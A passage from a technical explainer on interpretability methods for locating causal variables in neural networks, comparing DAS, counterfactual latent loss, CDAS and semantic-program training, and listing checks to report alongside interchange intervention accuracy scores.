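The state (3, 2, 1) in the three-neuron network never occurs on a real input, because H2 is always zero. Grant and colleagues measured such departures from natural states in the Alpaca experiment and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. If we swap enough pairs, some swaps will produce states outside the original shape unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates.

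Some departures from natural states are harmless. If a later layer responds only to the sign of a coordinate, changing its value from 2 to 5 doesn't affect that layer's output, even if 5 never occurs together with the rest of the state. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states.

They construct a network that shows the second case. The state has four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

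- U1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- U2 = b − 0.5
- U3 = a + b − c − d

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). U3 is zero for all four.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). U1 and U2 are then zero, but U3, which does not contribute to the network's ordinary answers, is 0.5, so the network answers A.

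Such an edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context number that favours it. On natural states, the network never answers C when the context number is below 1. After the edit, it answers C when the number exceeds 0.75. A test that used only numbers up to 0.75 would miss this.

The proposed remedy is the counterfactual latent loss, which was added to the DAS loss in the Alpaca experiment. For each swap, it averages natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce. It then penalizes the squared distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. A later version compares only the coordinates assigned to each variable and can replace the DAS loss entirely.

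They tested this version on artificial states with two meaningful coordinates, ten classes and 16 dimensions of noise. The distance between the swapped and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates, and IIA rose from 0.997 to 0.999. The learned maps also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

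The later version has been tried only on such small problems, and the loss penalises harmless departures from natural states along with pernicious ones. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Staying close to natural states also doesn't guarantee that an edit is harmless. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a DAS edit is never longer than the difference between the source and base states, yet it can raise attention to a site that the network normally ignores.

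### Other training targets

The objectives differ in when they stop rewarding a larger effect. Suppose whole-state patching gives the counterfactual label a probability of 0.95. The cross-entropy is then 0.051, and a direction that raises the probability to 0.999 cuts it to 0.001, so training favours the larger effect. A loss based on the logit difference, which Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, has no lower limit. A squared error is lowest at a chosen effect, so going beyond that effect increases the loss.

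Training DAS with cross-entropy doesn't always find the largest possible effect, because the loss falls only slightly when an already improbable base answer becomes less likely. On some sentences with "ever", the models gave the base's answer a median probability of 0.003 to 0.006, and the effect DAS found was well below the maximum.

Concept DAS (CDAS), which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the DAS swap but replaces the label with the network's full next-word distribution on the source input. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and is zero only when they are identical. If the source run gives the label a probability of 0.95, the loss is lowest when the run with the swap also gives it 0.95, so training does not push it to 0.999. Bao and colleagues argue that maximising the label's probability tends to cause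 overfitting.

Tanyel and Ayvaz included CDAS in their comparison. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites inside the network. The last column below gives the number of those sites where the learned swap did have one.

| Objective | Median effect at the last state | Sites with an effect where the whole state has none |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model | 4,300 |
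| Squared error to T | Within 3.0% of T | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model | 3,720 |

CDAS almost removes the excess at the last state, where patching the whole state also produces the source's output. At sites inside the network, CDAS still trains toward the source's final output, even when the site contributes nothing to that output. The squared error to T has the same problem.

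Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, also take their targets from the frozen network. DAS normally needs a complete algorithm to produce its labels, but the loss uses only the labels. In their method, the researcher therefore supplies a semantic program instead, which is a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

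In one example, the base prompt asks for the colour of coconuts and offers four colours. The list of answers is X, C, P and A, and the correct option, brown, is second. The source prompt is a different question with labels K, B, Q and D, and its correct option is fourth. Under the rule, swapping in the source's position should make the model answer the base prompt with A, the base's own fourth label.

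The reading is the model's probability for each label, rescaled to add up to 1. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other labels 0.05 each, the list holds a total of Z = 0.85, and the reading is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). With τ for the target reading, p for the probabilities after the swap, and q and Z for the reading and total after the swap, the cross-entropy splits into three terms:

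−Σ τᵢ log pᵢ = H(τ) + KL(τ‖q) − log Z

H(τ) is the entropy of the target, which training can't change. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the reading after the swap equals the target. The last term keeps falling until the listed answers hold all of the model's probability, so it rewards a stronger push, much as ordinary cross-entropy does. Muratore and Mathis drop this term for most of their tests of where a variable lies, but keep it for arithmetic.

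On MIB, a benchmark for locating causal variables, their method matched or beat the published DAS scores at the best layer in all but two comparisons, where it scored about a point lower. However, it had more training data, and the two methods were on par when given equal data and training time. On RAVEL, their method scored below DAS throughout.

Training on the model's own probabilities has a clearer advantage on questions that the network gets wrong. Gemma-2-2B answers 79.7% of a set of school science questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's own probabilities and another on the correct answers. When the model's answer to the source input was wrong, swapping the first subspace reproduced that answer in 85.9% of cases, and swapping the second did so in 72.1%. The first is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know how a network works,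 including its mistakes. The second scores higher on the benchmark's own metric, 71.45 to 70.03, which compares outputs with the correct answers.

The targets still come from the source's final reading, so the method may also produce effects at sites that the network doesn't use. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that intervening on a subspace can produce the right output through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

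### Checks to expect beside an IIA score

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score should be compared with the result of patching the whole state at the same site, on pairs where the source's own answer is the counterfactual label. The comparison should include log odds as well as accuracy, because accuracy doesn't show how the methods differ when both give the right answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing against the better of two whole-state results, one from patching the site alone and one measuring what the site adds when another part of the sentence is also patched at the same layer. Their figures for the film review, given as multiples of T, illustrate the possible outcomes.

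| Site | DAS | Whole-state patching | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the network accounts for all of the learned effect. At "cherished", the network accounts for about an eighth of it, and most of the rest runs through attention. At "I", the DAS effect is not evidence that the network uses the site. The excess effect at the last state doesn't depend on attention, so holding attention fixed doesn't reveal every excess. These measurements take at most five edited runs per test pair and no training.

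Testing whether intervening on a subspace leaves other variables unchanged requires a measure like RAVEL's Iso score, computed on pairs in which the source and base differ in several variables. Whole-state patching can't test for this isolation.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far swapped states are from natural ones, excluding differences in directions that later layers ignore, and repeating the swaps in varied contexts. For a subspace of an MLP block's neurons, swapping only the part that the next weights read can reveal whether the effect depends on variation those weights ignore, though the three-neuron network shows that passing this test doesn't prove that a direction is good.

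A paper that reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) should name the training loss, because IIA scores from different losses aren't directly comparable. A method that scores above DAS may have found a better subspace, or it may only push the model's output further. If its advantage disappears when both methods are trained to match the effect of whole-state patching, the second explanation is more likely.
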